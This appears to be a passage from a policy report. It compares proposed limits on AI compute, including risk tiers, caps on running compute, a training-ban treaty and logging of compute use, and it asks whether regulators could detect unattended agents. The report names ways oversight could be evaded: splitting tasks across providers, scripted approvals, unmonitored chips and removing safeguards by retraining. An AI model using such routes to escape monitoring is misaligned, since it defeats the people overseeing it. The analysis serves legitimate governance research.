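| China's draft export list, October 2026 | Exports of named technologies, including some for agents and computing clusters | Possibly, when a company exports the technology. Use over the internet is outside the draft |

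## Proposals that set separate limits for agents or workloads

The compute thresholds now in force don't distinguish between an assistant and an agent that use the same model, and several researchers have proposed alternatives. Three cases help compare these proposals: a chat assistant whose user reads every answer, one agent that works alone for days, and a million such agents running at once. Suppose all three use the hypothetical model from earlier, with 100 billion active parameters and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and that it is capable enough for each job.

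### Limits based on the kind of system

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the gravest risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert at one task and takes no actions. Under his plan, companies could keep building systems like these, along with general "Tool AI" that people control, but would face much stricter rules for systems strong in all three properties.

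Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out five risk tiers. A "safety case" here is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
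| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a permanent off switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Regulators could take years to set this up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Someone harmed by a product often has to show that a company was at fault. Companies that create or operate a system strong in all three properties would instead be strictly liable, which means paying for the harm even if they had been careful. A "safe harbour" would return a developer to ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used little compute, or could be reliably controlled.

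The exemption for passive systems covers assistive AI only if it meets a demanding definition. A passive system must be very limited in what it can do without direct human control, "even under modest modification". Under the tiers, a system likewise counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks alone. A developer can turn the hypothetical model into an agent with only a harness and some tools, so the chat assistant is not passive and belongs in RT-3 with the agent.

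Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One suggestion is to train models to be weak at planning, and another is to build "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the system less useful to assistive users, because planning is part of what they want. For example, the programmer replacing a shop's payment system began by asking for a plan.

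The exemption for small systems has the opposite problem. Its limits would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so they could be as high as 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for running. By the usual count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall under the training limit, including some very capable agents. Aguirre's count is stricter because a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. But a developer that trains models efficiently could still avoid strict liability for an agent that works alone for days.

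### A running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Aguirre's two caps would apply whether or not a system was passive. The training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is 111 times the hypothetical model's total. The running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

Chips that write text often wait for memory and seldom reach their rated speed. If they reach 10% of it, the cap permits the following on the hypothetical model:

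- useful speed: 10²⁰ × 10% = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- text: 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) = 50 million tokens a second
- agents writing 50 tokens a second each: 50 million ÷ 50 = 1 million

The number of agents allowed changes in proportion to the assumptions. The cap would allow 100,000 agents if the model had a trillion active parameters, or 4 million if chips reached 40% of their rated speed. Nvidia's measurements with DeepSeek-V4-Pro give a rough check. Measured in 8-bit operations, the cap equals about 20,000 GB300 chips or 50,000 of the older H200s. The GB300s would run 1.15 million agents at Nvidia's rate, and the H200s only 70,000. The same cap would therefore allow more agents as companies upgraded their chips.

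Aguirre writes that the world does not need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", but the cap would allow roughly that. Its main purpose is to prevent runaway superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool, and that only a low one would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. To limit a company to 1,000 agents, the cap would have to be 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 100 H100 chips. A chat service would reach that limit with about 108,000 users if each used 40,000 tokens a day.

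### One system or a whole cluster

How restrictive the running cap is depends on what it applies to, and Aguirre's texts are ambiguous on this point. The essay describes a limit on an AI system made of connected neural networks and other software. The appendixes define the rate as the compute used for the next output divided by the time since the last one, and describe this as roughly the speed of the whole cluster when a model runs steadily.

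If the cap applied to each agent separately, it would have no effect in these three cases. One agent or chat assistant writing 50 tokens a second takes up about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of rated chip speed, a millionth of the cap. A company could run a million or a billion agents without exceeding the cap.

Applying the cap to a cluster would keep the number of agents from growing past one million, but it would also limit a chat service to about 108 million users. A company could avoid the cap by splitting its agents between two clusters.

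Keep the Future Human also proposes a way of counting computation that could link agents wherever they run. The count for any output would include every computation that could have changed it, going back through earlier AI outputs until a person had significantly changed the input. Agents that read one another's messages would share a count, while unrelated customers would not.

Of the methods in these proposals, this one comes closest to building the difference between assistance and autonomy into a compute count. The running count resets when a user rewrites a draft before sending it back, and keeps growing while an agent works alone. Approval without changes would not reset the count, whether the user approved by reflex or read everything carefully.

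Under Aguirre's limits, the distinction would have almost no effect. An agent that writes 4.3 million tokens a day adds less than 10¹⁸ FLOP a day toward a limit of 10²⁷. A million linked agents would need about three years to reach it. The roughly 700 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face would take up 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s if OpenAI's models were the size of the hypothetical model. That is less than a thousandth of the running cap and below the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require companies to report. To catch groups of this size, a regulator would need a much lower limit that counted only linked, unattended work.

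### Limits on training that ignore use

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, take the opposite approach. Their draft treaty comes from MIRI's governance team and would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. It sets three limits on training:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
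- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute behind near-frontier models of August 2025 such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴), to leave some margin for better methods. The lower figure, 10²² FLOP, matches a hardware limit under which any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so hobbyists could train small models but not forbidden ones.

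The treaty would allow all three test cases on a model that predates it, but not on a new one, because the hypothetical model's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is nine times the limit. Inspectors would check that a data centre was running old models and not training new ones, but not whether anyone supervised the agents. The draft's definition of frontier training methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters, so a firm could probably still build a better harness for an old model.

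The limit on further training would affect agents more than assistants, because developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks. With the inspectors' approval, though, a developer could still use nearly 10²³ FLOP, which would take 100 H100 chips about a month at 40% of their rated speed.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, cost the industry money, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of extinction. People who use assistive AI would keep today's models but have to wait for better ones, even though assistance is not the main danger the treaty addresses. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, operators would have to switch the chips off, which could shut down chat services as well as agents.

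The treaty's technical body could exempt some activities, and the draft suggests medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples. These exemptions would depend on what the AI is used for rather than on the user's role. A self-driving car acts without anyone checking each decision, yet it could qualify for an exemption more easily than a general assistant used to write letters.

The team put few limits on running models because controlling it would require more invasive measures. But they say governments must control inference as well as training once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, or that could automate much of AI research. They wrote this in November 2025, before Anthropic reported how much of its own research Claude leads. Such a model may soon exist, if it does not already, and a treaty that preserved every existing model would then be too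 weak by the team's own standard.

A limit on pretraining loss would also apply regardless of how a model is used. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data. Such a limit would restrict the pretrained base model that assistants and agents share, but developers could keep training agents.

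In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that ability rose about half as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% of the frontier's rate. If leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit on loss could at best halve the pace of progress.

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two, their losses per token are 1.4 and 0.7. The second model would appear to have reached the danger zone even though it is no better than the first. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

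It would be harder to prevent developers from gaming a loss limit. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could still be very capable even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. They support a loss limit anyway, as a first standard that developers could improve, but they prefer to limit how much compute companies use for research.

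### Limits on what the compute is for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a plan in which each AI company would log its computing jobs and sort them into categories. The categories include serving customers, research, internal inference, classifiers that detect misuse, and idle chips. Internal inference covers the company's own use of its models, including coding agents and the practice attempts in reinforcement learning. The plan divides both research and internal inference according to whether the work makes AI more capable. The company would publish the share of its computing in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

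In one example, an agreement reduces the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Companies could therefore keep selling AI, and even sell more of it, while developing it more slowly.

This line depends on what the compute is used for, not on whether the AI is assistive or autonomous. A million unattended agents that process invoices for customers count as customer service, so the plan would not limit them. A researcher who asks a chat assistant to help design a better training method is using capabilities compute, even if she checks every line of the answer. The limit would apply to an agent that the company runs to improve its next model, but not to the same agent when a customer runs it to repair a shop's website.

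The plan thus addresses the danger of AI speeding up its own development much better than it addresses cyberattacks by customers' agents. Its categories are also hard to define. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They would count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Customer use counts too if the company later trains on the results. A company might also move its research onto someone else's chips, so they want each report to state that the company has not done so.

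Larsen and colleagues also warn that a company can move its compute back into research once the limits end or it breaks them, and progress will then jump. A loss limit would likewise let unused methods build up.

### Rules that count inference

Other proposals keep a training threshold but adjust it for how heavily someone runs the model. Ord suggested a rule that would cover every model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if its developer had trained it further to benefit from heavy inference. Ord cautioned that this rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear lines.

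In 2026 most of the models covered would fall under the second part, because developers now normally train models to reason at length. The rule would cover Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, for example. The higher threshold would apply only to models without such training, so in practice the rule would be close to a single threshold of 10²⁴. The rule would cover the hypothetical model in all three cases if its developer had trained it to reason at length, as developers of good agents do.

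Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a measure that does change with use: a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. They call it straightforward but imperfect. With Ord's rule of thumb as the weight, it becomes:

- score = log₁₀(training FLOP) + 0.7 × log₁₀(inference FLOP for the task)

On the hypothetical model, the short email from earlier takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and scores about 34.8, while an agent's job of 50 million tokens takes up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scores 38.3. A limit of 36 would allow the email and restrict the job. But it would also restrict a hard science question that takes 5 million tokens and scores 37.6, even if the model takes no actions and a person reads the answer before using it, so the measure separates light use from heavy use. If the limit applied to each task separately, a million agents would also get the same score as one.

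Disclosure would be a milder option than a limit. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to a model. They would then test for dangerous abilities at several budgets up to that maximum and, in high-risk applications, keep records of the model's reasoning for auditors. The European Union could add these duties as technical annexes to its code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers of open-weight models cannot control how others run them, so they would only publish the information with the model.

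In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget greatly lengthened time horizons, which shows why the several budgets matter. But the call is the wrong unit for an agent's budget. If a provider declares 100,000 tokens per call and an agent calls the model 500 times, the agent can use 50 million tokens without exceeding the declared figure. Caparelli Piochi notes that one task can involve hundreds of calls, so a budget for the whole task would fit the argument better.

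The poster also says that the combined inference of agents can far exceed the compute used in training. That can be true across all users, but even a single billion-token task uses only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

### The three cases compared

| Proposed limit | Main exemptions | Chat assistant | One long-running agent | A million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers and strict liability | Weak, narrow, passive or small systems, and those shown to be safe | Same tier as the agent, because the model can easily become one | Strictest tier that still permits use | Same tier, but may be too large for the exemption for small systems |
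| Running cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | None | Far below the cap | Far below the cap | About at the cap if it covers a cluster; far below if it covers each agent |
| Training ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing models; approved applications | Allowed only on an existing model | Allowed only on an existing model | Allowed only on an existing model, in a monitored facility |
| Limit on compute for capabilities research | Customer service, safety work | Limited only if it helps such research | Limited only if it helps such research | Limited only if they help such research |
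| Limit on pretraining loss | All later training | Depends only on the base model | Depends only on the base model | Depends only on the base model |
| Two-part training threshold | Models below the lower figure | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Declared inference budgets | Fewer duties for open-weight models | Provider declares and tests | Same, but a budget per call understates its use | Same, with no count of agents |

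Only the running cap and the exemption for small systems respond to the number of agents, and both would treat a large enough chat service the same way.

### The case for separate limits

Supporters of separate limits can point out that agents act without a person checking their work, which removes a safeguard against mistakes and large-scale attacks, so a rule that treats assistants and agents alike must be too strict for assistants or too loose for agents. The training ban, for example, is meant to prevent a superintelligent agent but would also stop a developer from training a better tutor.

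Aguirre also argues that if companies pay more for the harm their autonomous systems do, they have a reason to invest in tools that keep people involved. Aguirre thinks the world would lose surprisingly little, because scientists and doctors with powerful tools could achieve most of what people hope for from autonomous AI, though cures for some diseases would take longer.

Limits on running models can also apply to models that already exist. A training threshold doesn't restrict the use of an open-weight model released last year, but a limit on large clusters could still restrict how many copies of it a company runs. Ansari finds that researchers increasingly think training thresholds are useful for identifying models but that governments also need rules for inference.

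The objection to separate limits is that developers and customers can too easily switch a system between assistant and agent uses. If a law classified systems only by how a company presented them, the company could sell a chat assistant and leave customers to write the loop that turns it into an agent. If the law classified systems by what the model could do after a small modification, hardly any capable assistant would qualify for lighter treatment. Lighter rules for assistants would also fail to address the harm people could do with dangerous knowledge an assistant gives them.

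This reply is a strong argument against exempting passive systems. It is a weaker argument against limits on scale, because a company that wants to run a million agents needs the chips to do so, not just a changed setting. But a limit on scale would not prevent someone from misusing a single agent, and it would treat a popular assistant as if it were many agents.

### The case for a single limit

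A single training limit applies before the model exists, when few organisations are involved and nobody can yet copy or steal it. It gives companies no reason to relabel an agent as an assistant, and it doesn't require regulators to look into customers' conversations. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison for MIRI suggests that it still restrains capability to some extent.

However, a fixed limit becomes outdated as training methods improve. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would match the hypothetical model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues use a slower rate of threefold a year, at which this would take two years. They therefore also propose banning research into better training methods, though they admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea. Their training limit would not hold for long without the ban,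 so any comparison with separate limits should include the ban's drawbacks.

The single limit also depends on a clear distinction between training a model and running it. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that this distinction may become unreliable as developers rely more on inference and on adapting finished models.

The two approaches are compatible, and Aguirre's plan combines them by putting one training cap on every model and adding rules for autonomous systems. The larger disagreement is over the size of the cap, since Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP is 1,000 times the treaty's 10²⁴. In all three cases, a developer could train the hypothetical model under Aguirre's cap but not under the treaty's. No cap in between would allow the assistant and prevent the agents, because they use the same model.

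## Whether a regulator could tell the two uses apart

A law that treated an assistant and an agent on the same model differently would need evidence from the systems as they run. That evidence would have to show whether a person checked the AI's work, but reading leaves no record. At best, the person clicks or edits something afterwards, usually in an application on their own machine, outside the chips and data centres that compute controls now cover.

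### What each layer can record

| Layer | What an observer could record | What it reveals about a person's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Operations, memory use, power, traffic to other chips | Nothing |
| Data centre | Total power, network traffic | Nothing, though it may help show whether the chips are training a model |
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity, type and number of chips, hours used | Almost nothing |
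| Model provider | Account, tokens, requests to use tools, timing, often the text itself | Clues, such as long pauses or more text than anyone could read |
| Application | Permission settings, approvals, rejections, edits | Whether the software asked a person, and what the person did |

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant meters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a perfect meter would not distinguish assistive AI from autonomous agents, because an agent's next step and the answer to a homework question use the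 same kinds of arithmetic, and a chip often processes tokens from many customers in one batch.

Data centres and cloud providers can do somewhat better at separating training from other work. Classifiers that use power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure comes from cooperative clouds, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published rate of false alarms for detecting training from power use. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives an optimistic assessment that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much compute goes to training and how much to inference. That would help to enforce a training cap, but it would not separate assistants from agents, because both count as inference.

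A model provider, the company that runs the model for customers, has more information. It knows which account sent a request, how many tokens the request used, which tools the model called and how much time passed between requests. When the programmer in the earlier example approved edits to the shop's payment system one by one, the provider would have received a request, then nothing for a minute, then another. After the programmer pressed Shift+Tab, most of those pauses would have disappeared. But a slow software test also causes a pause, and a person may approve an edit within a second.

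Only the application has a direct record of the approvals. Anthropic has that record for Claude Code because it makes the product, but it sees much less of the agents that its customers build. A regulator would therefore depend on records from the company that built the application, and that company would have a reason to present its product as an assistant if assistants faced lighter rules.

### Twenty ways to govern a running model

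In September 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor use, seven verify that records are true, and seven restrict what a system can do. Ansari looked for each mechanism in the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026, and gave it one of four ratings.

| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology already in use | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions |
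| Two or three years away | 2 | Proof from sealed hardware of which model ran |
| Needs five to ten years of research | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy measured for each request |

The top rating means at least one major provider sells or uses the underlying technology, mostly for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity. It doesn't mean a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari checked the documentation by keyword and did most of the rating alone. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

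Ansari then rated each mechanism against different opponents. Against an ordinary user with few resources, 13 of the 20 were adequate. That fell to six for a user with moderate resources and three for a state. Against a state that runs the models itself, none was adequate and 17 were inadequate, because nearly all the mechanisms depend on an honest company operating the platform. The other three, rated partial, were proof from sealed hardware, signed records of tool use, and rate limits. The rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach a large scale, but a state with its own data centres might not. Nobody independently checked these ratings.

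None of the 20 mechanisms measures whether a person reads what they approve. The closest is permissions for agents' actions, which can require approval before a payment, for example. A regulator could require this approval today, and the application could record that someone clicked to approve.

### Identification, metering and logs

Providers identify customers much as banks do. They check who is opening an account, and may also ask large customers who owns the company and what it plans to do. Each later request carries a key that links it to the account. The provider adds up the account's use and reports to the authorities if it passes a set level. The April review describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud providers would track only chip-hours and issue warnings as a customer approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

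This tells a regulator whom to question after an incident. But Ansari cautions that current identity checks are less strict than those banks must carry out, and a single key may serve a company's whole staff as well as its agents. The criminals that the UK's cyber agency described in November often used illegally resold access, so the account would have been in someone else's name.

Metering is further along, because providers charge by the token. With each answer, the provider returns a record of how many tokens the model read, wrote and used for reasoning, and how many it took from a cache. A long run of requests consisting mostly of cached text, like those in the repair jobs described earlier, suggests a long job. Cache records are also weak evidence of timing. OpenAI's standard cache keeps text for only five to ten minutes without use, so a steady run of cached text suggests that the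 requests came in quick succession. This evidence is getting weaker because OpenAI keeps text longer for newer models. A person exchanging messages quickly with an assistant also produces the same pattern.

Dean and Larsen propose a log for AI companies in which each entry for customer use would give the account key, chip type, time, model and number of tokens, plus the transcript if the customer lets the company keep it. Entries for the company's own research would also name the agent that started the job and any agents the job started. An auditor could follow those links back to the last job started by a person, which is close to what a rule on autonomy needs. The scheme doesn't require such links for customers' agents.

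Auditors also need to know that the log is accurate. Anthropic and Google already attach a cryptographic signature to a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to use tools. The application sends the signature back with its next request, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the request if a required signature is missing. The provider can then be confident that nobody altered the earlier step, though an outside auditor can't yet check this independently.

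*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) sketches a stricter system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Devices on the network cables would capture the traffic, and the data centre would commit to its records in advance so it could not change them later. Inspectors would then pick records at random and check them on isolated computers, for instance by rerunning the work.

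Random checks can work well even when they cover a tiny share of the records. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%. Such checks would be much more likely to expose a large hidden operation than a single hidden agent. Inspectors could confirm that an agent took 500 actions and that someone clicked "approve" 500 times, but not that the person understood any of the actions.

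### Hard cases

A person who approves everything unread looks like a careful supervisor in most records. Approval times can expose some of these users, since nobody can read a 500-word change in two seconds. But a user who waits two minutes may not have been reading either, and a simple script can click the button after any delay. The application could measure attention fairly directly by occasionally proposing a harmless but obviously wrong action and recording whether the user rejects it, though this would annoy people who were paying attention.

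Companies might also split a long task into short ones to stay below a limit. This problem already exists for training. The April review cites a calculation that a developer could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect workloads that developers split up or modify to avoid regulation.

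Agents are harder to identify because their work already consists of short requests. A single provider could link those requests through the account and the repeated text. But if the customer keeps the agent's record on its own server and alternates steps between two providers, each receives only half the requests, and neither can calculate the agent's total usage unless they share customer data.

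Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to keep their data private. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can arrange for it to retain none of their data. Token counts and account names would still be available, so a limit on volume would still work. A classifier that needs to read the conversation could work only while the request is being processed. Cloud platforms can require longer retention. Google's keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's own retention policy.

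When a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider has a record of its use. The user can also retrain the model, which Ansari notes can remove built-in safeguards. These might include stopping to ask for permission. Ansari's fallback for such cases is to control the hardware, which would restrict the user's private assistant as much as an autonomous agent.

### What an error of 6% would cover

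Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to hide what they were doing. This is the error in a company's published breakdown of its compute, chiefly in the share that goes to making AI more capable. Their categories don't separate assistants from agents, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately a regulator could tell those two apart. The 6% figure is also a rough estimate for a system nobody has built, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

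An error of that size may be tolerable if the goal is to slow research. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, still far below the 66% in the example without a limit. The error would matter much more for a limit on agents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% would have equaled about 100,000 H100 chips, enough by the earlier estimate to run a million agents on the hypothetical model.

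The audit must also cover all of the company's compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company could get around a limit on unattended agents in the same way.

### How many assistive users a classifier would flag

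Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 2% of them run agents unattended in a way the law restricts. A classifier applied to the usage records catches 95% of those accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These error rates are assumptions that match the accuracy reported for detecting training, which is probably an easier task.

- Unattended accounts: 20,000, of which the classifier flags 19,000
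- Assistive accounts: 980,000, of which the classifier flags 49,000

The classifier labels 95% of accounts correctly, but 72% of the 68,000 accounts it flags belong to people who did nothing the law restricts. This happens because assistive users far outnumber people running autonomous agents. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Share of accounts that are unattended | Share of assistive accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong flags as a share of all flags |
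|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% |
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 17% |

Classifying accounts is also easier than classifying sessions, but a person may use the same account for assistive work in the morning and autonomous work in the afternoon. If the classifier judged each session separately and had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each assistive one, a person with 20 assistive sessions a month would have a 64% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

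A provider could reduce the errors by running the classifier only on accounts that produce a large volume of text. Suppose 10,000 accounts produce more than any one person could read, and half of them are unattended. The same classifier would correctly flag 4,750 accounts and wrongly flag 250, so only 5% of its flags would be mistakes. But it would never examine the other 15,000 unattended accounts. That may be acceptable if the aim is to limit large fleets of agents. This approach would be little use against one agent that makes a few dangerous decisions.

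### Privacy and cost

Wrong flags take up reviewers' time and can intrude on customers' privacy. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 68,000 flags in the first example, the work takes more than 11,000 hours, or about six years for one full-time employee. Reviewers may also have to read customers' conversations to settle doubtful cases, and most of those customers would be ordinary users of an assistant.

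Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to surveilling communications, and considers it unresolved whether privacy law, including the EU's, would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. Counting chip-hours or tokens is much less intrusive. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes protecting users by keeping confidential data inside the monitored data centre and releasing only information that both sides have agreed on beforehand.

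Verification at the level of data centres looks more achievable than any of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on pessimistic assumptions. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would take major investment. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on the methods. In the April review, Ansari is less hopeful about the mechanisms that matter most for a treaty, such as tamper-resistant meters and proof of how a developer trained a model, because they are also the least developed. The disagreement is mainly about verifying how much compute a state uses and for what broad purpose. Even if that were possible, a regulator still could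 not tell whether anyone was reading an agent's output.

The people most worth catching are the best able to avoid close monitoring. A criminal can move to an open-weight model or a stolen account, while a hospital that uses an assistant through a commercial provider cannot easily do either. Reading everyone's conversations to find unattended agents would therefore invade a lot of privacy for a modest gain in security. Identity checks and token totals are much less intrusive and can reveal large fleets of agents on commercial services.

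To catch honest mistakes, a regulator would do better to look at the application. A company that lets an agent make payments has its own reasons to record who approved what. A regulator could require companies to keep that record for payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and ask to see it only after an incident or when a company claims lighter treatment because a person is in charge. The company would then have to show that its staff review actions before approving them, for example by reporting how often they reject an action and how long they take to decide.
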